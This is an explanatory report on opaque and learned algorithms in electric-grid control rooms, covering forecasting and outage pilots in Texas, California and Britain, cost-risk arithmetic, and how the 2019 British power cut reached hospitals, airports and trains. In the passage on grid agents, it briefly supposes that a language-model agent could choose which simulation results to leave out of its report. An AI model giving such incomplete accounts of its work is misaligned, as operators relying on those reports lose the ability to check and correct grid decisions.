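# Opaque Algorithms in Electric-Grid Control Rooms: Reliability and Security Risks for Hospitals, Airports and Other Critical Services

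## What a grid control room does and where opaque algorithms enter it

A grid control room is the staffed centre from which a company monitors and directs part of the electricity network. Its operators track power from generating stations, over high-voltage transmission lines, to the substations where local distribution networks take over. They decide which generators raise or lower their output, which lines may come out of service for repair, and what to do when equipment fails. Control rooms range from those that cover one city to that of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand for all of Great Britain. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, with some 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

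Hospitals and airports are among those customers. The control room supplies their electricity, but hospital staff manage the wards and emergency generators, and the airport manages its runway lights. On an operator's screen, a hospital is usually just part of the load at a substation. An error in the control room affects a hospital or airport through its power supply, by changing whether power arrives or at what voltage and frequency.

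Control rooms have relied on software for decades. Most of it does calculations that an engineer can check, at least in principle. An opaque algorithm is a program whose users cannot trace its output to reasons they can check. This may be because the program learned its behaviour from data, is too complex, or has workings that its vendor keeps secret.

### Balance, voltage and the N-1 rule

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The match shows up in the frequency of the alternating current, which North American operators hold near 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) and which Britain's control centre holds at 50, as Ahmadi, in *Volta programme*, notes. When a power station fails, the spinning machines in the other stations make up the shortfall out of their own energy of rotation, and they slow down. The frequency at first changes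 at the rate

df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the energy stored in the rotating machines. Suppose a 50-hertz system stores 200 gigawatt-seconds and loses 1 gigawatt of generation. Its frequency then falls by 0.125 hertz each second. Left alone, it would be down a full hertz after about eight seconds, which is roughly where many such systems begin automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest. No person could diagnose the fault and telephone a power station in that time.

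Voltage problems are more local. Voltage can sag in one region while the rest of the system is fine, and operators correct it near the trouble by adjusting generators and transformers or by switching in equipment that raises or lowers it. Excessive voltage damages equipment, and if voltage falls too low it can collapse and cut off power to a region.

Operators must also prepare for failures that have not happened. Power divides among the available lines according to the laws of circuits, so when one line goes out of service, its share moves to the others almost at once. The N-1 rule therefore requires that the grid survive the sudden loss of any single major component. For example, two identical parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts could together carry 200, but the rule limits their combined flow to 100 because either one might have to carry it all. The unused capacity looks wasteful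 on an ordinary day, and there is steady commercial pressure to use better calculations to run closer to the limit.

### From a substation meter to a switching order

A meter on a transmission line at a substation might register 403 megawatts flowing to the next substation. Every few seconds, a communications unit sends the meter's reading, along with voltages and circuit breaker positions, to the control room's energy management system (EMS). This software collects measurements, estimates the state of the grid, raises alarms and sends commands.

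The measurements never quite agree. Meters have errors, readings arrive at slightly different times, and some do not arrive. A program called the state estimator turns them into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. In its usual form it searches for the state x, meaning the voltage at every point in the network, that minimises

J(x) = Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what the circuit equations predict for that reading if the grid is in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A precise meter therefore counts for more than a rough one. Redundancy also exposes bad readings. If a meter with a typical error of 10 megawatts shows 300 when the surrounding readings imply 400, its term in the sum is (100/10)², or 100, while an accurate meter's term is near 1. The software flags the meter and calculates the flow without it.

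Suppose the estimate is 400 megawatts, well within the line's limit. The EMS then runs contingency analysis, which recalculates the flows as if each important component had just failed, one at a time, and repeats the analysis every few minutes. In one simulated failure, a neighbouring line trips and the flow on the first line rises to 560 megawatts, above its emergency limit of 500. Nothing has failed yet, but the grid no longer satisfies the N-1 rule, and an alarm alerts the operator.

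The operator could lower generation at the sending end and raise it at the receiving end, which costs money, or close a third line that is currently open. The operator tests closing the line in a study copy of the network, finds that the same failure would now lead to a flow of 470 megawatts, and writes a switching order that lists the breakers and switches to operate, in sequence, with a confirmation at each step. In many regions, the system operator gives the instruction and the company that owns the line carries it out. Within seconds, the substation sends new readings and the estimator starts again.

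Opaque algorithms could enter at nearly every link in this chain. They could produce the demand forecast that the study assumes. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed generative models, the family behind ChatGPT, to help state estimation where there are no meters. ERCOT sees a possible use later in the chain. Its program for finding the cheapest dispatch within the network's security limits runs so slowly that staff must restrict the number of real-time studies, and a learned model might speed it up. A mistake early in the chain can make the final answer wrong even if every later step is correct. If the state estimate is badly wrong, for example, contingency analysis will test outages on a grid that differs from the real one.

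### Who acts, and how fast

| Time available | Who or what acts | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | Protection relays | Trip the breakers around a short circuit |
| About a second to several seconds | Speed governors on generators, fast batteries, low-frequency relays | Change output automatically; shed load if frequency falls too far |
| Several seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control, run from the control room | Send generators new output targets every few seconds |
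| Minutes | Operators, with dispatch software | Move generation, switch lines, order load shedding |
| Hours to a day ahead | Scheduling staff | Choose which generating units will be ready |
| Weeks to months ahead | Outage planners | Approve maintenance on lines and power stations |

In the top half of this table, machines already have to act without human approval. But a protection relay, which disconnects equipment within a fraction of a second when measurements cross set limits, follows settings that an engineer chose and can test on a bench. Learned models are new there. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the relaying committee of the engineers' professional body (IEEE PES PSRC), lists one neural-network method for detecting high-impedance faults under emerging applications. An example of such a fault is a fallen wire on dry ground that draws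 too little current to trip an ordinary relay.

Most of the newer algorithms are used for tasks in the lower half of the table, where a person has time to review an output and disregard it. This is a meaningful protection, but it is weaker when the person has three minutes rather than three hours.

### Three sources of opacity

The contrast between a learned model and a conventional one is clearest in a small dispatch problem. A town needs 300 megawatts. A distant power station can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour, over a line that carries at most 200 megawatts. A station in the town charges $50. With g₁ for the distant station's output and g₂ for the local one's, the optimiser has to

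minimise 20g₁ + 50g₂, subject to g₁ + g₂ = 300 and g₁ ≤ 200.

The answer is 200 megawatts from the distant station and 100 from the local one, at a total cost of $9,000 an hour. Anyone can check that these numbers satisfy the equations. The more expensive local station runs because the line from the distant one is full, and one more megawatt of line capacity would save $30 an hour.

Engineers can also train a neural network on thousands of past solutions to the same kind of problem. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, passes them through a simple curve and repeats this over several layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs resemble the examples. The trained network is very fast, but suppose that one day it returns 206 and 94. The total is right and the cost is lower, but the line is overloaded by 6 megawatts. An engineer who knows the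 limit can catch this by checking the answer against it. But the engineer can't find the faulty rule by inspecting the network, because no single weight represents the line's limit, and the weights don't plainly show which demand pattern will next produce the same error.

NESO has been exploring a similar trade-off in physical simulation. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics, whose fast fluctuations require a slow, detailed method called electromagnetic transient simulation. Current±'s *NESO uses neural networks for grid stability* describes a project with the consultancy Transmission Excellence and the universities of Bristol and Bath to build a neural network that can replace the simulation, with the goal of matching its accuracy. The slow simulation would remain useful for checking the network's results when there is time to run both.

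A model that learns from data can still be readable. A decision tree, for example, is a series of if-then questions that a person can follow from top to bottom. But a system that combines many parts can be hard to explain even if each part is simple. ERCOT's forecasting tools for batteries and large flexible loads average the results of seven kinds of model, including a decision tree and a random forest, which itself combines many trees. A separate neural network with a form of memory supplies additional forecasts for some extreme weather. An analyst could explain one of the trees, but would find it much harder to explain why the average has moved by 200 megawatts since the last update. Conventional optimisers can be hard to explain for the same reason. The two-station problem above is small enough to solve by hand, but a real one has thousands of generators, lines and possible failures,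 and its answer can surprise the people who wrote it.

Vendor secrecy can make an algorithm opaque even when its rules are easy to read. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory distinguish utilities that build their own AI, those that buy products containing AI, and those that install field devices with AI on board, such as smart meters. Large utilities can test several tools on their own test beds, while small ones usually buy and often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change anything. There are also arrangements between building and buying, such as VoltWrite, a private generative AI platform that Dairyland Power Cooperative built for its own use and now offers to other rural cooperatives.

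The remedy for opacity depends on its source. A contract can open a vendor's documentation, and a simpler design can reduce complexity, but neither makes a large neural network readable. For that, ERCOT points to explanation methods such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one particular prediction. These methods can show an operator that temperature drove today's forecast, but not that the forecast is right. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction between a story that rationalises an output afterwards and an explanation that someone can test.

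### What American and British control rooms use in late 2026

Announcements about AI on the grid often leave unclear whether a system is in daily operational use, in a pilot, or only announced, and how much authority it has. In advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the algorithm's suggestion, while in active control the algorithm operates equipment itself. The learned systems described below inform or advise operators, and none of them switches power lines itself.

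Forecasting is the established use of these algorithms in control rooms. In Texas, ERCOT had put its battery and large-load tools into service by August 2025. Every hour, they predict how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, covering the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. Staff use them to spot and analyse problems in the market. In Britain, The Energyst's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* reports that NESO has adopted a learned solar forecast. British demand forecasting is much more manual. NESO describes a team that prepares national demand forecasts in half-hour steps and updates them by hand through the day, and a project to test whether models that adapt to live data could do the updating.

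Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* also lists a forecasting partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

A forecast carries no formal authority, but it influences which power stations are warm and ready four hours later. If it is far too low, the operator may have no good options left by the time the error is visible.

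Outage management has the best-documented pilot. An "outage" here is usually planned. A company asks to take a line or generator out of service for maintenance, and the system operator checks that the grid can do without it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) handles hundreds of outages a day. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how staff read each request, look up past cases and procedures, enter data in the grid software and run calculations. A wrong entry can carry through to later studies, which would then include a line that is out of service.

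CAISO's supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), built a language-model tool called Genie for this work. It consists of several agents, small programs that each use a language model for one task. One picks out key terms in a request, including its free-form notes, and flags discrepancies. Another searches for similar past outages. Others compile nightly summaries for the operators. Genie retrieves procedures and past requests and bases its answers on them, which reduces fabricated answers. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a user asking which maintenance requests could limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. They state that operators keep the final decision.

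Genie largely finds the three relevant documents among hundreds. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that it would make California the first state to actively manage outages with AI, but his other remark, "we're not really doing predictions here", describes the tool better. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and integration into CAISO's outage software was planned for December. Industry Insider reported that Genie would start "by early next year" and that CAISO would set the criteria for success. CAISO's review of 2026 lists "artificial intelligence readiness" among the year's investments in its control centre, which leaves open whether Genie has gone into regular service, so it is safer to still class it as a pilot.

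Alarm handling is at an earlier stage. A serious disturbance sets off alarms across the network, many of them from the same fault, and the operator has to find the cause. In 2022 CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation. Its concerns included data overload and the mental load on operators. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. NLR's response is eGridGPT, which combines a language model with grid simulations and visual displays. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, shows a dashboard from the same project that uses an on-site computer to apply a model to alarms, so the data need not go to an outside cloud service. The dashboard is a laboratory tool,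 some way from being a product that control rooms depend on.

Britain's most ambitious work concerns dispatch. NESO's staff schedule generating units from a day ahead to four hours ahead, according to NESO's *Volta* project summary for a scheduling adviser. NESO (2025) counts 47 steps in the process, most of them manual. The £1 million adviser project, with the company Faculty AI, was due to run from May 2025 to February 2026. A £1.6 million companion project set out to build a new real-time demand predictor. Both belong to NESO's Volta programme, whose larger aim is a new optimiser that looks ahead over a series of time steps and uses learned forecasts. In April 2026, slides from an energy regulators' conference (ERRA, 2026) still described NESO as undertaking to develop and implement that optimiser. NESO's *The Volta programme* also announces a partnership with Tapestry, the grid project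 of Alphabet's research lab X. Faculty's *Improving network stability with machine learning* presents a tool that advises on voltage, which the company calls a proof of concept.

American operators show a similar gap between interest and use. PJM, the system operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, wrote of "exploration" and "experimentation" in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding the development of tools to support operators in real time, which does not mean that control rooms are using them. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) covers ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection, the process of connecting to the grid. Because this is planning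 work, there is time to find a mistake before it affects grid operations.

ERCOT does not yet use language-model assistants in live operations, but its list of potential uses includes a model that reads system data during an emergency and recommends actions such as load shedding. In the same document, ERCOT cautions that these models are less reliable in critical applications because they are probabilistic and can handle only a limited amount of text at once. If both points hold, a hard-pressed operator would find the tool most attractive when its errors would do the most harm.

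Researchers are already studying agents that operate grid software themselves. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a basic loop in which the agent takes in the state of the system, reasons about it, calls a tool such as a power-system simulator, records the result and repeats. If asked whether a line can be taken out of service tomorrow, such an agent might build the case, run the power-flow program, find an overload, try a different arrangement and report back. An engineer can check the equations behind the simulator's results, but the language model would choose which cases to run and which results to leave out of the report. Errors can also accumulate from one turn of the loop to the next, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out, so a wrong assumption in the first study may affect every later one.

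## Why operators hesitate to hand over real-time decisions

In 2019 three researchers at US national laboratories told Utility Dive why grid companies were making so little use of neural networks. Kibaek Kim of Argonne National Laboratory described a network that, in simulations, responded to the failure of a transmission line 12 times faster than human operators. But he said researchers "do not fully understand the underlying mathematics" of such networks or "why they work so well". He expected that they eventually would, but could not say when. Until then, he warned, an algorithm might respond incorrectly to something unknown.

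Qiuhua Huang of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said researchers could see that a network did what they had designed it to do, but not exactly how it got from its inputs to a final decision. Yingchen Zhang, of what is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, said the goal was to take operators "out of the loop" altogether. He thought this would need time and trials because a wrong decision on the grid, unlike a bad film recommendation that a viewer can ignore, could black out the whole system.

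Kim also blamed a shortage of suitable hardware and software, but machine-learning forecasts now run every hour in Texas. The laboratories have also changed their designs. In the 2019 experiments, the neural network chose the corrective action itself. Argonne National Laboratory now has a system called GridMind, in which language models coordinate several agents. One schedules power production, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find where equipment could fail. The language models interpret the task and suggest a strategy, but conventional, tested tools produce every number.

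GridMind's design works around Huang's problem without solving it. The language model still chooses which calculations to run, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large neural network arrives at a particular output.

### What the industry told NERC

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, surveyed the industry about these algorithms in 2024 and received 47 responses. Generating switching orders had the lowest mean score for use of any task, at 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 5. Yet 97% of those who answered rejected avoiding the technology altogether.

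These two results are compatible. An engineer might reasonably want a learned model to forecast demand but not to be involved in switching, because a wrong step in a switching order can put voltage on a line where a crew is working.

The percentages also show that some of the 47 people skipped questions. If all 47 had answered, one dissenter would give 98% and two would give 96%. With ordinary rounding, 97% requires one dissenter among 29 to 39 people. The mean of 1.08 does not fit 47 whole-number scores either, since a total of 50 points gives 1.06 and 51 gives 1.09.

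If 34 of 35 respondents rejected avoidance, the share of the whole industry that favours it could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level, even if NERC had drawn the respondents at random. People who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The survey is therefore decent evidence that only a minority favours avoidance, though it is weak evidence of that minority's size. The low score for switching orders is more reliable. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the margin of error on the mean would be about 0.4, and the mean would still be far below the middle of the scale. But a sample this small can't reliably rank tasks whose means are close together, or compare large utilities with small ones.

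*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on a larger group, 110 experts. Its questions separate the uses people consider a priority from those already in service, which is helpful because enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence that anyone relies on it.

### Whether operators need an explanation

Control-room staff were wary of new tools before neural networks arrived. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) draws on decades of experience installing such tools and lists six conditions for acceptance. The tool must address a real problem, be accurate, resolve the problem unambiguously, present a clear message, be available around the clock, and let users take manual control if it malfunctions.

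The six do not include an explanation of each output. Cassiadoro and colleagues raise explanation later, when they discuss software that would estimate the risk of an operating decision. They want operators to see which factors the software considers and how it combines them, so that operators can judge how far to rely on it. On this view, an explanation is one way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and there may be others.

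Operators can check some outputs without an explanation. The line's limit was enough to expose the dispatch that put 206 megawatts on a 200-megawatt line. The lack of an explanation does the most harm when there is no quick check, as when an algorithm recommends disconnecting 300 megawatts of customers to prevent a voltage collapse. The operator can't confirm that the collapse is coming without running a study, and there may be no time for one. If the operator complies and the lights stay on elsewhere, nobody learns whether the disconnection was necessary.

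Organisations in other industries also differ in what they base trust on. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, cars, banking and energy. Some of the practitioners' organisations relied on engineering discipline or operating experience, others on statistics or on limiting what the AI could do. The interviews concerned software development, so they don't settle what a control room should accept, but they are evidence against the idea that trust requires a full explanation.

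Vendors have noticed operators' hesitation. Knuckey (2026), in *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, quotes Yuriy Yuzifovich of the software company GlobalLogic on language models that answer from a utility's own documents. He says the models are right most of the time, but "you don't know when" one is wrong. Knuckey concludes that the efficiency argument fails if a person has to verify every output. This is true of a summary of a long procedure, where checking means reading the procedure, but much less true of a dispatch schedule, which ordinary software can test against the line limits in moments.

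The vendors' requirements for reliable AI include giving the same answer to the same question under the same conditions. Repeatability helps an investigator reproduce an error but doesn't prevent one, since the network that wrongly returns 206 megawatts will do so every time. The vendors also require that the system be able to reply that it does not know, which is more useful for safety and harder to achieve.

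### Rare events

Matt Schnugg of GE Digital told Utility Dive in 2019 that machine-learning models do best on events that have happened many times, and less well on "Black Swan events without a data pattern". His company's storm model improved as it was trained on more outages.

A grid's historical data may contain few or no examples of a rare emergency. A control room that saves a snapshot of the grid every five minutes collects about 1.05 million in ten years. If an emergency happens once in 20 years on average and lasts two hours, there is about a 60% chance that the ten-year archive contains no example of it. A single occurrence would account for only 24 snapshots, and a model that got all 24 wrong could still be right on 99.998% of the archive.

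Human operators also get little experience with rare emergencies. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so infrequent that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, yet must remain competent to do so. Companies use simulators to train operators for these tasks, and developers can use simulated emergencies to train algorithms too. Missing data is therefore a weaker objection to algorithms when engineers have thought to simulate the emergency.

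The case for hesitating remains strong in conditions the algorithms haven't encountered. An operator who sees a strange combination of readings can still reason from how circuits behave, suspect a broken meter, or phone the substation and ask someone to check. A neural network trained to map readings to actions will produce an action, and unless its designers have added some way of recognising unfamiliar conditions, that action will look like any other output. Operators also misread strange situations, but they often know when they don't understand what is happening and can then act cautiously.

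### Responsibility and records

Santee Cooper, Google's forecasting partner, wants to "automate the routine" while leaving accountability and risk management with people, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Most companies would probably say something similar. Under this arrangement, the operator on shift can be blamed for following a wrong recommendation, and also for overriding a correct one, when there is a record that the recommendation was right.

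Operators already answer for decisions that rest on software they did not write, such as contingency analysis, but they can question its results, for instance by trying a remedy in the study copy of the network. If an opaque algorithm gives them no way to do this, they can formally approve its output but add little judgement of their own. Time pressure makes this worse, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

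The same gap appears after an incident. In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to establish which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a count of utilities. Some of these three things would also be harder to establish than others.

To establish what the system read and what it did, the utility has to save the input readings, the exact version of the model, its output, what appeared on the operator's screen and what the operator then did. With all of these records, an investigator can run the model again and get the same recommendation. The investigator can't do this if the vendor has replaced the model and kept no copy. A company can fix such gaps in the records with storage and a contract, however opaque the algorithm is.

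Determining why the system made a recommendation is harder. An investigator can change one reading at a time and see when the recommendation changes. If it changes only with a particular voltage reading, and that meter turns out to have been faulty, the investigator has learned something useful without examining the inside of the neural network. When thousands of inputs interact, the same method may not produce such a clear result.

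Poor records can also be a legal problem. An opinion piece in Utility Dive discusses AI tools that monitor utility networks for intruders under federal security rules. If a utility can't explain such a tool's conclusions to an auditor, it can admit this, which is a violation, or reconstruct an explanation afterwards, which may be worse, according to the piece. These rules cover security monitoring, not the dispatch of power, but a control room that can't account for a load-shedding decision would be in an equally awkward position. Regulators also lack information. New York regulators, who have ordered utilities to list their uses of AI, said the extent of that use "remains unclear".

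### Small savings against large losses

Even a reliable algorithm may not be worth having if its rare failures are expensive enough. Let S be the yearly saving, L the cost of a blackout and Δp the amount by which the algorithm raises the chance of a blackout in any year. The expected yearly gain is

S − Δp · L

which falls to zero when Δp = S/L. If the algorithm saves $10 million a year and a blackout costs $5 billion, the break-even is 0.002, or 0.2% a year. One additional blackout in 500 years would cancel the entire saving.

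The figures are illustrative, but a saving of $10 million is plausible. Tami Wilson, Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, hopes that better weather forecasts will save the utility millions of dollars a year. She said a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that covering a shortfall on a very hot or very cold day can cost up to $100,000 an hour. At that price, covering 100 hours of shortfalls would cost $10 million.

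The result depends heavily on what an error can do:

| Consequence of an error | Assumed cost | Added frequency that cancels a $10 million yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| A day of emergency power purchases | $2.4 million | About four times a year |
| A local outage | $50 million | Once in 5 years |
| A regional blackout | $5 billion | Once in 500 years |
| A prolonged, wider blackout | $50 billion | Once in 5,000 years |

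A forecasting tool can be wrong quite often and still pay for itself if its errors mostly lead to extra purchases, but a tool that can start a regional blackout can't. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, a self-assessment guide for grid companies, similarly has them choose uses of AI partly by the consequences of failure.

A risk of 0.2% a year is about 2.3 failures in ten million hours. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that he or she aimed for one failure in a hundred million hours, which is about 23 times stricter. So the break-even is not an absurd engineering target, but showing that a system meets it would take far more operating experience than any control room has.

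The calculation can also favour the algorithm. Suppose a region has a 2% risk of a $5 billion blackout each year and the algorithm lowers it to 1.8%. That is worth another $10 million a year, which doubles the benefit. But a 2% risk means one blackout in 50 years on average, so operators cannot tell from the historical record whether the new risk is 1.8% or 2.2%.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion, it breaks even at an added risk of 2% a year, ten times what its customers should accept. The operator on shift gets no share of the $10 million and might lose a career, so almost any added risk is too much. That could explain a good deal of hesitation, even about algorithms that would benefit everyone else.

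Some of the reluctance has little to do with opacity. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, observes that with any new grid technology, every utility wants to be third in line rather than first. Advocates quoted in E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* blame years of rejections by regulators. They have products to promote, but their complaint is plausible. A utility that can't recover the cost of a tool has little reason to try it, so better explanations alone would not bring these algorithms into control rooms.

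### The case for moving faster

Human operators cause blackouts too. In September 2011 a technician at an Arizona substation missed a step in a switching procedure. A major transmission line tripped, and within minutes about 2.7 million customers had lost power across Arizona, southern California and northern Mexico. The grid should have survived the loss of one line, so the technician's mistake was only part of the cause. But the mistake was in switching, the work for which NERC's respondents gave algorithms their lowest score.

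An algorithm could check the orders rather than write them, which Cassiadoro and colleagues include among the most valuable opportunities for automation. GlobalLogic showed Knuckey a model of a substation in which the software blocked an attempt to open a disconnector, a switch that can't safely interrupt a heavy current, because a circuit breaker had to open first. Ordinary interlocks have enforced this rule for decades. The software is new in that it took the rule from the utility's written procedure, without an engineer coding it by hand. If it blocked a correct step, the crew would usually lose some minutes. If it missed an error, they would be no worse off than before, as long as they were still checking for themselves.

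Workload is a stronger argument for automation. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, staff in a major disturbance face a flood of alarms while handling several tasks with different deadlines and comparing the outputs of poorly connected tools. ERCOT expects decision support to help its operators act faster in such moments. On quiet shifts, the repetitive work is boring, and bored people make mistakes. Cassiadoro and colleagues consider such work a good candidate for at least partial automation, with monitoring where an error would matter. The most training data is also available for this work.

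Experienced staff are retiring as well. Knuckey describes veterans who can tell by listening whether a substation is working properly. A company that waits ten years for a better understanding of neural networks may by then have lost the people best able to catch a network's mistakes.

Some events happen too fast for any person to keep up with. In simulations, Huang's algorithms reacted to voltage problems in milliseconds, before an operator could have read the first alarm. Speed is a reason to automate, but automation need not be opaque, as protection relays show. The case for a learned controller depends on whether any fixed setting can cope with the range of conditions it will face. A developer can test this by running a learned controller and a fixed-setting one on the same simulated faults.

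Advocates can also point out that control rooms already depend on software that few people understand. In August 2003 the alarm system at an Ohio utility stopped working, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that they were missing alarms. Lines failed one after another, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. The fault was a timing error in a very large conventional program, and engineers needed weeks to find it. Although the program was readable in principle, this had not made it safe, but it did let the engineers correct the faulty code and leave the rest alone. The usual remedy for a neural network is further training, which can also change answers that were right before.

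## Tracing what a power cut does to hospitals and airports

The $5 billion blackout cost in the break-even calculation is a total, so it doesn't show how much the harm varies from person to person. An office loses an afternoon's work, while a patient on a ventilator may die if the battery runs out before the hospital's generator starts.

To learn what a control-room decision could do to a particular hospital, someone has to follow the wires to it. Suppose an algorithm recommends disconnecting 30 megawatts at a substation. The power leaves the substation on several feeders, each a line or cable that supplies one part of the district, and one of them also supplies the hospital. Whether any patient is at risk depends on the rest of the chain:

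| Link | What to find out | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Which feeders the action would switch off | The grid company |
| Feeder | Which sites it supplies, and whether another feeder could take over | The local distribution company |
| Site connection | Whether the site has a second supply, and from which substation | The distribution company and the site |
| Internal network | Which wards or terminals depend on which supply, and how long switching takes | The site's engineers |
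| Backup supply | What it powers, how fast it starts, how long the fuel lasts | The site's engineers |
| Outside services | Whether water, telecoms and transport lose power too | Several companies, each for its own part |

A control room's own data covers the first two rows and perhaps part of the third. According to NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), British network companies do not know which of their customers the government classes as critical national infrastructure, because the government treats that information as highly sensitive. An algorithm trained on control-room data could therefore rank feeders by megawatts, but not by the consequences of losing them.

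### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. Relays cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, which is routine. But the grid lost more than 1,130 megawatts of generation within about a second, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts because its turbine controllers reacted wrongly to voltage fluctuations. A 244-megawatt steam turbine at Little Barford power station shut down when its speed sensors disagreed, and about 150 megawatts of small local generators also tripped.

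Many other small generators had relays set to disconnect them if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 hertz a second. ESO, the system operator that later became NESO, put the energy stored in the system's rotating machines at 210 gigawatt-seconds. With 1.13 gigawatts missing, the frequency would at first have fallen at

50 × 1.13 / (2 × 210) ≈ 0.135 hertz a second,

which is just over the setting. Another 350 to 430 megawatts dropped off. The total loss was now about 1,500 megawatts, and the operator held reserves for 1,000.

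The reserves nevertheless stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped, followed by more small generators. At 48.8 hertz, relays automatically cut off 1.15 million customers, shedding 892 megawatts of load. The frequency was back to 50 hertz within five minutes of the lightning strike, and everyone had grid power again within 45 minutes.

Some of the small generators may have disconnected because of settings a manufacturer had programmed into their electronics. Ofgem noted that such settings could be hidden from the network companies and even from the generators' owners. Vendor secrecy creates the same kind of opacity in a control room, although no machine learning was involved in the generators' case.

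The effects on hospitals were mild. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), the review by a committee of government, regulator and industry, lists four affected hospitals. Load shedding disconnected two, and the other two were disconnected by their own internal safety systems, which reacted to the disturbance. All four switched automatically to backup power. Ipswich Hospital was not subject to load shedding, but its demand on the grid halved in 14 seconds as its own protection operated.

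Newcastle Airport lost its grid supply for 18 minutes, but ESO reported that its batteries and standby generator kept essential services running smoothly. A second airport had a longer disruption, of about 50 minutes, even though load shedding had not disconnected it. It switched to backup power, and a fault on its internal network then disrupted services such as the check-in hall.

Trains fared much worse, even though the overhead lines that power them stayed live. About 60 trains of two related types shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although their specification required them to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 hertz. Drivers restarted half of them. The rest had to wait for a technician with a laptop, because a software change then under way on the fleet meant drivers could not reset them. ESO put the number of trains that needed a technician at about 30, but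 Ofgem later counted 22. The stranded trains blocked the lines into two of London's main stations during the Friday rush hour. Rail companies cancelled 371 services, and delays continued into Sunday.

The power cut also had unexpected indirect effects. Some water-pumping stations failed to switch to their backup supply, which lowered water pressure for 3,000 customers, and an oil refinery that had shut itself down safely took several weeks to resume full operation. Someone who knew only which feeders lost power, and for how long, could have predicted almost none of this.

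### Why a listed hospital can still lose its supply

Under the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), network companies divide ordinary customers into 18 blocks with nearly equal demand. In a long shortage, they would cut off the blocks in turn, three hours at a time, but keep sites on the Protected Sites List connected for as long as possible. The list can include air traffic control centres and some major hospitals with emergency departments, but National Grid warns that organisations have to apply for a place on it.

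A site is easiest to spare from a power cut when it has its own feeder. If a 3-megawatt hospital shares a 12-megawatt feeder with shops and houses, the company has to leave all 12 megawatts connected and disconnect other customers who use the same amount. The shops and houses keep their power only because they share the hospital's feeder.

The list also needs time, because the rota is for shortages that people can see coming. Even a faster version that the industry runs without emergency powers requires at least eight hours' warning. On 9 August, the load shedding came little more than a minute after the lightning.

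In an emergency that fast, low-frequency relays disconnect customers automatically. Each relay cuts off whole feeders and cannot pick out one building. Britain's scheme has nine stages, which together can disconnect up to 60% of demand. The Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the transmission system, did not require companies to spare hospitals or airports. Ofgem accepted that isolating particular sites is generally unfeasible, but found that some companies had thought much harder than others about what was on the feeders they assigned to the first stage. Newcastle Airport asked for protected status three days after the power cut. Protected status would help the airport in a planned rota, but would not by itself move it to a different relay.

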